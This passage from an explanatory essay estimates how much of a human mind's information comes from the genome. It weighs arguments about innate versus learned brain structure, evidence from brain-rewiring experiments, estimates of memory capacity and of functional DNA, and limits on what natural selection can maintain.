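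The definition of learning from scratch allows for plenty of innate structure. The genome can still supply the rules for changing connections, the rules for producing output, the wiring between regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes says that even a cortex with 50,000 wildly different innate learning algorithms would count, so learning from scratch doesn't imply a small innate design. That conclusion requires a second hypothesis, cortical uniformity, which Byrnes also accepts. Under this hypothesis, every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm with different settings.

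He assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to the learning part. The cortex and the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions, make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum another 10%. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which work from birth. In *Two subsystems*, the next essay in his series, he compares the contents of the steering part to the code in tax software that specifies which form each state requires. Both consist of many specific rules that no general principle would produce. In the steering part, these include which muscles to contract to vomit.

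The steering part controls some behaviour by itself. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The steering part also sends rewards and error signals to the learning part. Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards gaining status, so similar learning algorithms learn very different skills.

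This division allows a reply to Zador, since the steering part could produce the newborn skills he cites. Byrnes complains that Zador discusses learning and innateness for the brain as a whole. He cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a human baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. Byrnes admits that such evidence is hard to interpret. Newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does, which may look like imitation, but they also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has also had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

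Rat pups are a harder case for him. Their place cells form a map on the pups' first outing, and these cells are in the hippocampus, which belongs to the learning part of the brain. The map is new content, so the hippocampus may still fit the definition. But an algorithm that learns this quickly must have a good deal of useful structure built in.

Zador also objects that a child has too little time to learn the way some artificial systems do. Engineers trained one vision system on more than ten million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask about one question every second for a year to get as many. The objection applies to learning from labelled examples, but a child also receives a huge amount of unlabelled input. Zador accepts that a better algorithm might exploit this input, though he doubts that this could explain how some animals function within hours of birth.

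Byrnes also argues that some of the cortex and cerebellum has to learn from scratch because its input wiring is random. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. Recording even one arbitrary yes-or-no choice for each cell would take 6.25 gigabytes, eight times the size of the genome. If the mixing is random, the meaning of the mixed signals can't be built into the cells that receive them, so those cells have to learn it.

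Like Ehrlich's gene shortage, this arithmetic doesn't rule out a compact rule for the wiring. Better evidence that the wiring is random is that genetically identical fruit flies are wired differently in the equivalent part of their brains. A commenter on Byrnes's essay who knows neuroscience doubts that the argument extends to the cortex. Neighbouring cells there tend to respond to similar things, so a cell with random inputs from one small neighbourhood still gets a fairly predictable signal, which evolution could build on.

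Counts of cell types independently support the division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review article that has not been peer-reviewed, discusses recent atlases that sort mouse brain cells by gene activity. The atlases contain thousands of neuron types, with the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but mostly repeat the same few types. Chen and Macosko conclude that a learning region can grow enormously without much more design information in the genome.

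This fits a small innate design for the cortex, but a count of cell types doesn't measure bits of DNA or show whether the connections between those types are learned. Wiring rules like those Zador describes could also work with a few repeated types. The atlases are better evidence about where evolution has added variety than about how much knowledge is built into the cortex at birth.

Nobody has measured how long the steering part's rules are. One commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions. The commenter supports this only with a version of Ehrlich's comparison between genes and synapses. At Kurzweil's 25 bytes a line, ten thousand lines would be 250 kilobytes.

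### Whether the genome can point at a learned concept

If people learn their concepts, innate drives can't easily refer to them. Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues this with the example of fearing death:

1. An innate circuit that makes people afraid whenever they think about death has to connect to the neurons that represent death.
2. Those neurons get their meaning through learning, and nobody can predict which neurons they will be.
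3. The DNA sequence is the same before and after the learning.
4. So the genome cannot specify a direct connection from those neurons to fear.

Turner compares this to the difficulty of finding the concept "tree" inside a trained artificial network. He thinks the same obstacle prevents the genome from directly detecting thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or another person's status. This obstacle doesn't apply to the senses. Retinal cells are in predictable places, so the genome could specify a detector for cute faces that connects to them and triggers a reward.

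The genome could easily hold the 37 bits needed to specify one neuron, but no single set of 37 bits would identify the right neuron in everyone.

Learning may put each concept in roughly the same place in every brain, so a circuit could find the concept of a person by looking there. Turner argues that such a circuit either doesn't exist or isn't why people care about each other. People who are blind from birth have very different functional areas in the cortex, so the circuit would fail in them, yet they still care about other people. In his judgement, the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events is about 3%.

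A commenter replying to Turner gives the example of imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns to follow its mother. The commenter suggests that an innate circuit detects a simple cue, such as a large moving object nearby, and trains a second circuit that later recognizes the mother herself. The innate circuit has to be right only during a short early period. If it is wrong then, the chick follows a human or a glider. The commenter thinks attraction, jealousy and empathy could develop in similar ways.

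Turner answers that imprinting relies on things the chick can see directly, so it doesn't require access to an abstract concept. He cannot think of a crude signal that would reliably indicate that someone is being cheated, for example. This is a fair challenge to the longer list of emotions. But imprinting shows that an innate drive can become attached to a learned concept without the genome specifying that concept's location in advance.

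Another commenter argues that animals had circuits for hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. On this view, the cortex learns to predict the signals from these circuits, including signals about the state of the body, so its concepts form with ties to those signals. Thinking about a dangerous person with a weapon can then set off the old fear response. Turner agrees that his essay should have discussed this, but asks for evidence that this mechanism gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

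Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that could reconcile the two sides. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes what he calls Thought Assessors, circuits in the learning part of the brain that learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when it senses slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns in the cortex come before laughter, and as the child's concepts become more abstract, it starts to respond to jokes. The genome has to specify only the original trigger and the rule for learning to predict it. Asterisk says the theory's details are far from validated.

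A genome could identify a concept by example. It could store a few highly compressed pictures of trees and connect a drive to whichever neurons responded to them most strongly. Nobody has found such a mechanism, but the genome would not have to specify where those neurons are, and ten one-kilobyte pictures would take only 10 kilobytes. Turner's argument is therefore strong against fixed connections to abstract concepts, but weaker against innate procedures for finding those concepts. On either account, the innate part can be short, and most of the detail in an adult's fears and desires depends on learning.

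### Experiments on deprived and rewired brains

In the 1960s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of newborn kittens shut and opened it two or three months later. Most cells in a normal cat's primary visual cortex respond to both eyes. In these cats, almost none responded to the eye that had been closed, and the cats behaved as though that eye were blind. Closing an adult cat's eye did not have this effect. Hubel and Wiesel later found that kittens were most vulnerable in their fourth and fifth weeks, when closing an eye for a few days was enough to change the cortex.

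Normal vision requires experience. But when Hubel and Wiesel closed both of a kitten's eyes, many cells still responded, so the damage from closing one eye came largely from competition from the open eye. In very young kittens that had never seen a pattern, they also found cells that already responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle. Later researchers disputed how precise this early tuning was. The commenter who doubted Byrnes's argument about random wiring cites similar results as evidence against the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

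Closing an eye changes the responses of millions of cells, but whether the eye is open or closed is one bit, so the effect does not show that vision supplies a lot of information.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur (2000) tested whether ferrets could learn to see with their auditory cortex. In one half of each newborn ferret's brain, they removed areas that fibres from the eye normally reach and cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which then passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. The researchers trained the ferrets to go to one side for a reward after a sound and to the other after a light, using lights whose signals reached only the normal half of the brain.

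When the researchers showed a light to the rewired half, the ferrets treated it as a light and not as a sound. They still did so after the researchers destroyed the remaining visual relay on that side, but not after the auditory cortex was destroyed too. In the same year, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur found that cells in rewired auditory cortex respond most strongly to lines at particular angles and form a map like the one in visual cortex.

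This result is the best evidence here that a region's input helps determine its function, and it is hard to explain if the genome gives each region a finished, specialized program. But it doesn't show that the cortex starts out blank. The new maps were less orderly than normal ones, and the ferrets saw less sharply through the rewired pathway. Cannell points out that crude surgery could explain the shortfall, but so could innate differences between the two regions. Visual and auditory cortex could also share much innate structure that suits both kinds of input.

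Waves of activity in the retina, which train the visual system before the eyes open, further complicate the dispute. Todd McLaughlin and colleagues (2003) studied mice that lack part of a receptor needed for normal early waves. The map from the eye to the midbrain remained coarse, although the molecular tags that guide the fibres were present. In 2021 Xinxin Ge and colleagues reported that, shortly before a mouse's eyes open, the waves tend to move across the retina in the direction that images will move when the mouse runs forward. Interfering with this pattern impaired the later development of cells that detect motion.

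The brain seems to learn from the waves, which supports the idea that activity shapes connections. But the animal generates the training material itself, from instructions in its genome and the layout of its retina. Byrnes allows for this in a footnote, suggesting that the waves may act as fake sensory data for learning in the womb. He makes a similar point with an imaginary bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but not produce one. The bird could learn to sing by trial and error, without an outside example.

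When we measure description length, such learning counts as part of the innate design, because it adds no information from the animal's surroundings. Orientation preferences in a kitten that has never seen a pattern are evidence against learning from the outside world, but they don't show that the genome specifies each connection. A short learning rule and a short recipe for waves could produce the same preferences.

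### How much a person takes in and how much stays

Estimates of what a person learns range from about a megabyte to tens of petabytes. Some measure storage, some measure throughput, and others measure raw input.

The largest storage figure comes from synapses. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) reconstructed a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus and looked for pairs of synapses that joined the same two cells. The synapses in each pair had the same history of activity and were almost identical in size. The researchers used the closeness of this match and the full range of synapse sizes to estimate that a synapse could have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, which amounts to about 4.7 bits (log<sub>2</sub>26). If every synapse in a human brain could store that much, 10<sup>14</sup> of them could hold 59 terabytes.

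Thomas Landauer (1986) estimated the size of human memory using experiments that tested people on texts they had read or pictures they had seen. He calculated how much information they must have kept to do better than people who had not seen the material, and found that they kept only about one or two bits per second. Allowing for forgetting, he put a lifetime's memory at around 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 125 megabytes. Turing had guessed that a machine would need the same number of bits to converse convincingly.

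Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much information an adult English speaker stores about the language. Their best guess was about 12.5 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes, with a range from 0.1 to 5 megabytes. Word meanings accounted for about 12 million bits and syntax for only about 700 bits. The syntax figure assumes that the learner can already consider the possible sentence structures and only has to choose among them, so the estimate excludes any innate machinery for grammar.

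In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measured human information throughput. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English text contains roughly one bit per character because so much of it is predictable, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. They found similar rates in other tasks, such as playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. They estimated that the senses take in around 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second, a hundred million times more.

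Sixteen waking hours a day for 20 years come to 4.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. At 10 bits per second, that makes 4.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 526 megabytes, which is about two-thirds of the genome's raw size:

| Quantity | Basis | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensory input over 20 years | 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second | 53 petabytes |
| Capacity of synapse strengths | 4.7 bits for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses | 59 terabytes |
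| Human genome | Two bits per base pair | 764 megabytes |
| Behaviour over 20 years | 10 bits per second | 526 megabytes |
| Lifetime memory | Performance in memory tests | 125 megabytes |
| One language | Words, meanings and syntax | 1.6 megabytes |

Raw input is so large partly because it is repetitive. The eye receives nearly the same picture with each glance at a room, and most of what differs has no lasting effect on the brain. Synapses can also hold much more information than the brain remembers, because the brain may use many synapses to store one fact reliably, and the strengths of many synapses may reflect chance.

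These figures concern how much experience contributes to a mind and don't change the cap on the innate design. A brain can't learn more from its senses than they supply, so raw input sets a strict but very loose limit on what experience contributes. Synaptic capacity limits only the information held in synapse strengths. By Zador's count, a record of which neurons connect could take up to another 460 terabytes.

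The 526-megabyte figure measures the information in what a person does, so it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the brain learns. A brain could learn much that never shows in behaviour, and much behaviour repeats old habits and requires no new learning. The match with the size of the genome is therefore a coincidence, though it shows that a lifetime's behaviour needn't contain vastly more information than DNA.

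Landauer's figure is a closer measure of the experience term because it counts what people retain. If it is roughly right, an adult's testable memories contain less information than the raw genome. That would weaken the argument, based on the number of synapses, that learned content must be thousands of times larger than the innate design. But Landauer's tests cover facts, words and pictures, and largely miss skills such as walking and the tuning of the visual cortex. The comparison also depends on how much of the genome's 764 megabytes matters.

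A description of a typical adult could replace petabytes of visual input with a short recipe for generating ordinary scenes. Language is harder to replace, because a typical adult has to use the same words as other people.

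## How many of the genome's bytes matter

The part of the genome that matters may contain less information than the 125 megabytes Landauer estimated for a lifetime's memory. The genome's total of 764 megabytes shrinks if we compress the sequence without losing a letter, count only functional DNA (the part whose exact sequence natural selection maintains), or count only the DNA the brain needs.

### Compression without loss

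Wang's figure of 580 megabytes for the strongly compressed genome is about 1.5 bits per base pair, compared with two uncompressed. That is a small saving for such a repetitive sequence. Half to two-thirds of the genome consists of inactive transposable elements, the remains of DNA that once copied itself from place to place (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020, *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*). One might expect these to compress as well as the repeated ribosomal DNA.

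But most of these copies are old, and each has collected its own mutations. Suppose a copy differs from the original at 20% of its positions, and the three other letters are equally likely at each change. Recording where the changes are takes 0.72 bits per position, and recording the new letters takes another 0.32, so the copy still needs more than one bit per base pair. If 30% of the positions differ, it needs 1.36 bits.

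Lossless compression has to keep every one of these accidents because it must reproduce one particular genome exactly. To describe a typical human, we can replace any stretch whose exact letters make no difference to the body with a random sequence of the same length, which a short program can generate. This could save far more than compression does, but only if we know which letters matter.

### Two meanings of "functional"

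The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) project maps biochemical activity along the genome. Its researchers looked for DNA that cells copy into RNA, places where transcription factors attach, and features of the packaging around DNA. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the genome.

Evolutionary biologists usually call a stretch of DNA functional only if some mutations in it would harm the organism, so that natural selection tends to remove them. This definition is stricter than one based on activity, because a cell can do things to its DNA that make no difference to the animal. For example, transcription factors are proteins that recognize short DNA sequences, and a particular sequence of eight letters turns up by chance about 47,000 times in three billion base pairs. A transcription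 factor may attach to many of these places without any effect.

There is evidence that this happens often. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports that a comparison of 15.6 million transcription factor binding sites with the genomes of other mammals found no sign that evolution had preserved 88% of them. He takes this to mean that such binding only rarely regulates a gene. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, add that ENCODE's share depends on the choice of experiments and statistical cut-offs. A later ENCODE paper, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, looks for activities with "mechanistic roles" in regulating genes, but doesn't require that the animal would be worse off without them.

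DNA can also matter to an animal even if the order of its letters doesn't. In a conference abstract, *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution* (2016), the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur calls DNA "literal" if selection acts on the order of its letters and "indifferent" if selection acts only on whether it is present. A spacer of a million base pairs would be indifferent DNA if it only had to keep two genes apart. Describing it would take about 20 bits for its length, rather than two million for its letters. So even if all of ENCODE's 80% mattered in some way, its description could be much shorter than the raw count suggests.

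### Estimates from other species

Geneticists find the DNA that selection preserves by comparing species. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but carriers of harmful ones leave fewer descendants. DNA where mutations are harmful therefore accumulates fewer differences between species than chance would produce, and geneticists call it constrained.

Rands and colleagues used insertions and deletions to estimate how much DNA is constrained, meaning that selection preserves it. In DNA that changes freely, the distances between neighbouring insertions and deletions follow a predictable pattern. Real genomes have more long stretches without any than this pattern predicts, and the size of the excess gives the amount of constrained DNA. By this measure, humans and mice share about 69 million base pairs of it, humans and horses about 111 million, and dogs and ferrets about 136 million. More closely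 related species share more, which suggests that genomes keep gaining functional DNA in some places and losing it in others. The researchers estimate that half of today's constrained DNA outside the protein-coding sequences has been gained or lost within about 130 million years. Extrapolating to the present, they conclude that selection preserves 8.2% of the human genome (range 7.1% to 9.2%). Only 2.2% has remained constrained in both humans and mice since their last common ancestor.

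*Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023), from the Zoonomia project, compared far more species, 240 in all. It used ancient, inactive repeats to estimate how fast DNA changes without selection. At least 332 million base pairs of the human genome, or 10.7%, change more slowly than that. Ponting gets 11.6% from the same count because he divides by 2.85 billion base pairs. He notes that the count is a third higher than Rands and colleagues found, and that the method does not account for differences in mutation rate between regions of the genome. Some of the DNA that appears constrained may therefore just mutate slowly.

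Christmas and colleagues could individually identify 101 million constrained base pairs. Four-fifths of them lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, so an estimate based on proteins alone, like Baum's, leaves out most of the sequence that selection preserves.

Another comparison from 2023, *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes*, covers only primates and reports 157 million base pairs of constrained sequence. The figure may be lower only because primates separated more recently than mammals as a whole, so they have had less time to accumulate the differences that make constrained DNA stand out.

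In *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2017), Graur calculated how much functional DNA a population could have before harmful mutations exceeded what it could tolerate. He concluded that the functional share of the genome cannot exceed 25% and is probably between 10% and 15%, according to Kever's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*.

The table converts these shares into bytes at two bits per base pair:

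| Source | What it counts | Share of the genome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCODE Project Consortium | DNA with biochemical activity | 80% | 611 megabytes |
| Graur | The most that a population could maintain | 25% | 191 megabytes |
| Christmas and colleagues | Constrained DNA in 240 mammals | At least 10.7% | 83 megabytes |
| Rands and colleagues | Constrained DNA in pairs of mammals, extrapolated to the present | 8.2% | 63 megabytes |
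| *Identification of constrained sequence elements* | Constrained DNA in 239 primates | 5.1% | 39 megabytes |
| Christmas and colleagues | Individually identified constrained positions | 3.3% | 25 megabytes |

The estimates from comparing species are more relevant to description length than ENCODE's, because they concern the exact sequence. They are also roughly similar to Kurzweil's 50 megabytes, which gives his figure some of the biological evidence it lacked.

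Two bits per base pair is too much even for constrained DNA. Three letters of DNA can hold six bits, but they specify only one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, which takes 4.4 bits. Changes that leave the protein the same often have little effect on selection. Christmas and colleagues found constraint at 74% of the coding positions where any change alters the protein, but at only 19% of those where no change does. However, a description that drops the unimportant letters may have to record how long some of the gaps are, which would add bits that the table omits. A more serious concern is that comparisons between species can miss DNA that is under weak selection or became functional only recently.

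### The brain's share

Kurzweil's even split is unreliable because organs share genes, and most human genes are active somewhere in the brain. Suppose, for illustration, that the brain and other organs share 60% of the functional DNA, that only the brain needs 20%, and that only other organs need the remaining 20%. A description of the brain alone would then need 66 of Zoonomia's 83 megabytes, but adding the brain to an existing description of the rest of the body would take only 17 megabytes.

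The relevant number for a self-contained innate design is 66 megabytes. This includes a lot of information that keeps cells alive but has little to do with thinking, such as the genes for enzymes that release energy from sugar. A description of the brain's circuits might omit these genes, but one that works by simulating the embryo's growth would need them.

Regulatory DNA should be easier to divide among parts of the body, since some of it controls a gene in only one kind of cell. But constraint shows only that a sequence matters, not where in the body. ENCODE has no functional annotation for half of the constrained positions that Christmas and colleagues identified. Ponting suspects that researchers have especially neglected rare cell types and the early stages of development, which are where one would look for instructions for building a brain.

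### Yudkowsky's limit of 25 megabytes

Instead of counting functional DNA, one can ask how much of it natural selection could protect from mutation. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky argued as follows:

1. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection keeps one in eight, which amounts to log<sub>2</sub>8, or 3 bits. Mammals manage about 1 bit per generation, as if two children in four survived.
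2. Every harmful mutation costs one death on average, however mild it is. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death.
3. Mammals make about one copying error for every 10<sup>8</sup> bases in each generation. With 10<sup>8</sup> meaningful bases, there would be about one harmful error per genome per generation, which is roughly what one bit of selection can remove.
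4. At two bits each, 10<sup>8</sup> bases hold 25 megabytes.

The idea of a speed limit came from earlier work, and Yudkowsky added the number. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura described natural selection as a process that accumulates genetic information. George Williams argued in 1966 that most species reached a limit on their complexity long ago. In 1995 R. P. Worden calculated that a species can gain only about as many bits per generation as selection supplies, however large its population.

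To check the argument, Yudkowsky wrote a simulation in which each pair had four children and the fitter half of the population survived. The results did not match the argument. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and advised readers not to cite his calculation.

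A later summary on the forum LessWrong explains the failure. One mutation may cost one death on average, but a single death can remove many mutations at once. Let each individual carry M harmful mutations on average. With random mating, this number varies between individuals by about √M, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √M. If there are L meaningful sites and the mutation rate is μ, new mutations raise the average by μL per generation. The two balance when

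μL ≈ √M

If M can grow in proportion to L, the largest possible L is on the order of 1/μ<sup>2</sup>. With μ = 10<sup>−8</sup>, that is 10<sup>16</sup> sites, more than three million times the length of the genome.

No real species could maintain that much. The calculation assumes that selection ranks individuals perfectly by their number of mutations, and that they can survive errors at a large fraction of all sites. It still shows that a limit of 10<sup>8</sup> bases doesn't follow from one bit of selection. The individually constrained positions in the Zoonomia comparison also come to 25 megabytes, but this doesn't support the limit, because the count depends on a strict statistical threshold. A looser threshold raises it from 3.3% to 7.6% of the genome, or 58 megabytes.

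### Aaronson's objection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had objected to the argument for a different reason. In a comment on the essay, he wrote that it confused a bit of selection, which can rule out half of the possibilities, with a meaningful base in the biologist's sense, which is one that does something. He imagined a programmer whose software grows partly by random additions and partly by copying and modifying earlier code. Even if the programmer can choose at most K bits, far more than K bits of the finished program, perhaps all of them, could do something useful.

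Yudkowsky conceded that when a gene duplicates and the copy takes on a new function, the genome can gain many meaningful bases for few bits of selection. But he replied that copying errors affect each of those bases separately, so selection has to protect them all, however they arose. His limit was on the number of meaningful bases, not on how far they could be compressed.

The reply separates the two quantities, but it relies on the claim that each base needs its own share of selection, which the simulations contradict. Aaronson's distinction still matters for description length, because if the K choices and the rules for copying were enough to reconstruct a working program, its description could be much shorter than its functional code. Aaronson doubted that they were enough, because the result also depends on the random additions. A short program that generates random-looking numbers could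 supply those additions, but he pointed out that this requires an unproven assumption about such programs.

### Harmful mutations and the imaginary perfect person

Graur's ceiling of 25% also rests on an argument from harmful mutations, and such arguments have given very different answers. *The Case for Junk DNA* describes two. Each person has about 70 to 150 new mutations. If a species can tolerate only one harmful mutation per person, about 1% of the genome can be functional. Later estimates of 2.1 to 10 harmful mutations per person raise the figure to at most 10%.

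Graur added a limit on fertility. Harmful mutations lower the average number of surviving children, so parents must have more children to keep the population from shrinking. As Galeota-Sprung and colleagues reconstruct the argument, it compares the average person with one who has no harmful mutations at all, whose fitness (expected number of offspring relative to the average) would be

e<sup>2nu</sup>

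Here n is the number of functional sites and u is the rate of harmful mutation at each. If 5% of the genome is functional and u is 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, a person with no harmful mutations would be about five times as fit as the average. Graur treats this ratio as the fertility the population needs and allows at most 1.8, or 3.6 children per couple. At this mutation rate, at most about 2% of the genome could then be functional. Comparisons between species have found a larger share to be constrained, which is a good reason to distrust the method.

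Galeota-Sprung and colleagues think the mistake is the perfect person. With 5% of the genome functional and each mutation reducing fitness by 1%, the chance that a given person has no harmful mutations is about e<sup>−320</sup>, so nobody like that will ever live. They calculate instead the fitness of the best person likely to occur among a billion, which is about

e<sup>5√(nus)</sup>

where s is the harm each mutation does. Suppose that the entire genome were functional. The perfect person would be almost 10<sup>14</sup> times as fit as the average, which is absurd. The best real person would be 7.4 times as fit if each mutation reduced fitness by 1%, and only 1.2 times as fit if each reduced it by 0.01%. The researchers conclude that harmful mutations are unlikely to set a low ceiling on the functional share. They make no claim about what that share is, and the evidence from other species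 still suggests roughly a tenth.

### What weak selection can maintain

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define genetic information by comparing many imagined runs of evolution with selection to many without it. If selection always produces the same letters at n sites that would otherwise be random, the genome contains 2n bits of genetic information. If selection only makes one letter somewhat more likely than the others at a site, that site contains a fraction of a bit. This measure is close to the amount of information needed to describe a typical human, because it reflects how much harder it is to find a workable genome than a random one.

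They measure the cost of selection by how much individuals differ in fitness:

C = Σ x<sub>g</sub>w<sub>g</sub> log<sub>2</sub>w<sub>g</sub>

In this formula, x<sub>g</sub> is the share of the population with genome g, and w<sub>g</sub> is the fitness of those individuals relative to the average. If the fitter half leaves all the offspring, w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, so C is 1 bit, which is Yudkowsky's figure for selection per generation.

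How much information this cost can maintain depends on the strength of selection at each site. Consider a site with two possible letters in a population of N individuals. Under strong selection, the better letter is almost always present, so the site holds about 1 bit. About Nμ harmful mutations appear there in each generation, and removing each one costs about 1/(N ln 2). The total cost is μ/ln 2, so one unit of cost can maintain

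(ln 2)/μ bits

With μ = 10<sup>−8</sup>, this comes to 69 million bits, or about 9 megabytes. Yudkowsky's limit has the same form and is about three times as large.

Weak selection maintains far more information per unit of cost. If s is the advantage of the better letter, the site holds only about N<sup>2</sup>s<sup>2</sup>/(2 ln 2) bits, but the cost of maintaining them is only about Nμs<sup>2</sup>/(2 ln 2), a ratio of N/μ bits per unit of cost. (A more exact version for larger populations is N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)].) Hledík and colleagues use 10,000 as the effective size of the human population (the size of an idealized population in which chance would have the same influence). With that value and the same mutation rate, one unit of cost could maintain 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or 125 gigabytes. The raw genome holds less than a hundredth of that, so its length would set a tighter limit than selection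 does.

The gain comes from spreading information across many sites. Each weakly selected site has little effect on an animal, but thousands together can determine a trait such as height. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 such sites, with selection slightly favoring one letter at each. The sites held 88 bits in total, less than a tenth of a bit each, and maintaining that information took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. That is about 50 times as much information per bit of selection as strong selection could have maintained at the same mutation rate.

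The same idea refutes the speed limit that Kimura and Worden calculated. They left out chance, in effect assuming that selection determines the outcome completely. Pushing a new mutation into the whole population in one generation gains only one bit per unit of the cost of selection, but a slight advantage that improves the mutation's odds can gain up to N bits per unit, where N is the population size. Hledík and colleagues prove that a sexual population can gain at most 2N bits per unit of cost each generation. At a cost of 0.03, a population of 10,000 could in theory gain up to 600 bits per generation, or 75 megabytes in a million generations.

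They consider it unlikely that our ancestors did so, since some selection was strong and some of its gains were later reversed. The model for maintaining information is also simplified, with only two possible letters at each site. In its most efficient form, the sites affect fitness independently and sexual reproduction shuffles them freely. In real genomes, neighbouring sites are inherited together and mutations interact, which makes selection less efficient. Without any shuffling, a population can maintain only about (ln N)/μ bits. The model therefore can't establish how much information the human genome holds, but it removes the reason for thinking that selection could never maintain more than 25 megabytes. It also implies that DNA without detectable constraint could hold considerable information in total, so the estimates from comparing species aren't strict upper limits either.

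A genome may be able to hold more information than an animal needs. In his thesis, *Genetic information and biological optimization* (2024), Hledík finds that larger populations maintain more information and achieve higher fitness, but also that selection favours ways of regulating genes that need less information for the same fitness. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that selection gains information through deaths, since selecting the best of N variants means losing nearly all the others. Gaining ten bits would mean losing about a thousand variants. An animal that learns can instead gain information by discarding wrong guesses.

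### Humans and chimpanzees

Smith assumed that only 2% of the 40 million or so recorded differences between human and chimpanzee DNA lie in DNA that matters. If a tenth of the genome is functional and the differences are spread evenly, about 4 million of them lie in functional DNA. Specifying the position and letter of each difference takes about 13 bits in total, or 6.5 megabytes for all 4 million. The half that arose on the human side takes a little over 3 megabytes.

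This estimate is probably too high. Selection removes many changes from functional DNA, so the differences there should be sparser than elsewhere. Bush and Lahn (2005), in *Selective Constraint on Noncoding Regions of Hominid Genomes*, found this kind of selection in humans and chimpanzees, in candidate regulatory regions they had identified from other animals. Many of the remaining changes will have little effect, and only some of the others affect the brain.

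The old speed limit of one bit per generation would make the figure much smaller. If the lineages split five million years ago and a generation lasts 20 years, there have been 250,000 generations, so selection could have added only 31 kilobytes. That lies between Smith's two estimates of 6 and 81 kilobytes, but the agreement is weak evidence now that the limit no longer holds. At 600 bits per generation, selection could have added 19 megabytes over the same period.

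A short list of changes can have large effects. Humans lack a working copy of the gene *CMAH*, which other great apes have, because a deletion removed 92 base pairs. The deletion takes about five bytes to record, and it eliminated an enzyme that alters molecules on the surface of cells. Researchers once speculated that this loss helped the human brain expand. Christmas and colleagues found the gene inactive in 40 of 239 mammal species, including some rodents and bats, so the loss can't be enough to produce a human brain.

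Like Smith's 6 kilobytes, these few megabytes leave out the much larger amount of information that the two species share. Christmas and colleagues found at least 359 million constrained base pairs in the chimpanzee genome, or 90 megabytes at two bits per base pair. The count depends on the quality of the genome sequences and the choice of species, so they don't conclude that chimpanzees have more functional DNA than people. But the changes could make a human brain only in combination with inherited DNA, which on these figures is more than ten times their size.

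## How much information the egg and the womb supply

A genome needs a living egg to produce a brain, and in mammals the egg needs a womb. Kurzweil, Carmack and Baum leave the term for the egg and womb, K(egg and womb | genome), out of the sum of contributions to a mind. The omission hardly matters if the term is a few megabytes, but it would be serious at several gigabytes.

### The jukebox and the aliens

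In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked where the information is when someone presses a button on a jukebox and a song plays. The button only selects the record that holds the music. He asked whether DNA contains an organism's form or merely triggers the release of information already in the chemistry around it.

A jukebox needs less than eight bits to select one of 200 songs, while a three-minute song at CD quality takes up about 30 megabytes. If a genome worked like a jukebox button, we couldn't infer anything about a brain's complexity from the genome's size. The size would still limit how many different brains the same kind of egg could produce, just as eight bits can select at most 256 songs. So even without knowing how the egg uses the genome, we can put a limit on how much information the genome adds to what the egg already supplies.

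A cell can make a protein that no organism has ever made if someone writes the sequence into its DNA, whereas a jukebox can play only the songs on its records. At least for proteins, then, the sequence supplies the content. Larger structures can be triggered more like songs on a jukebox, as when the gene *Pax6* sets off the growth of a whole eye, but most of the instructions for the eye are elsewhere in the same genome.

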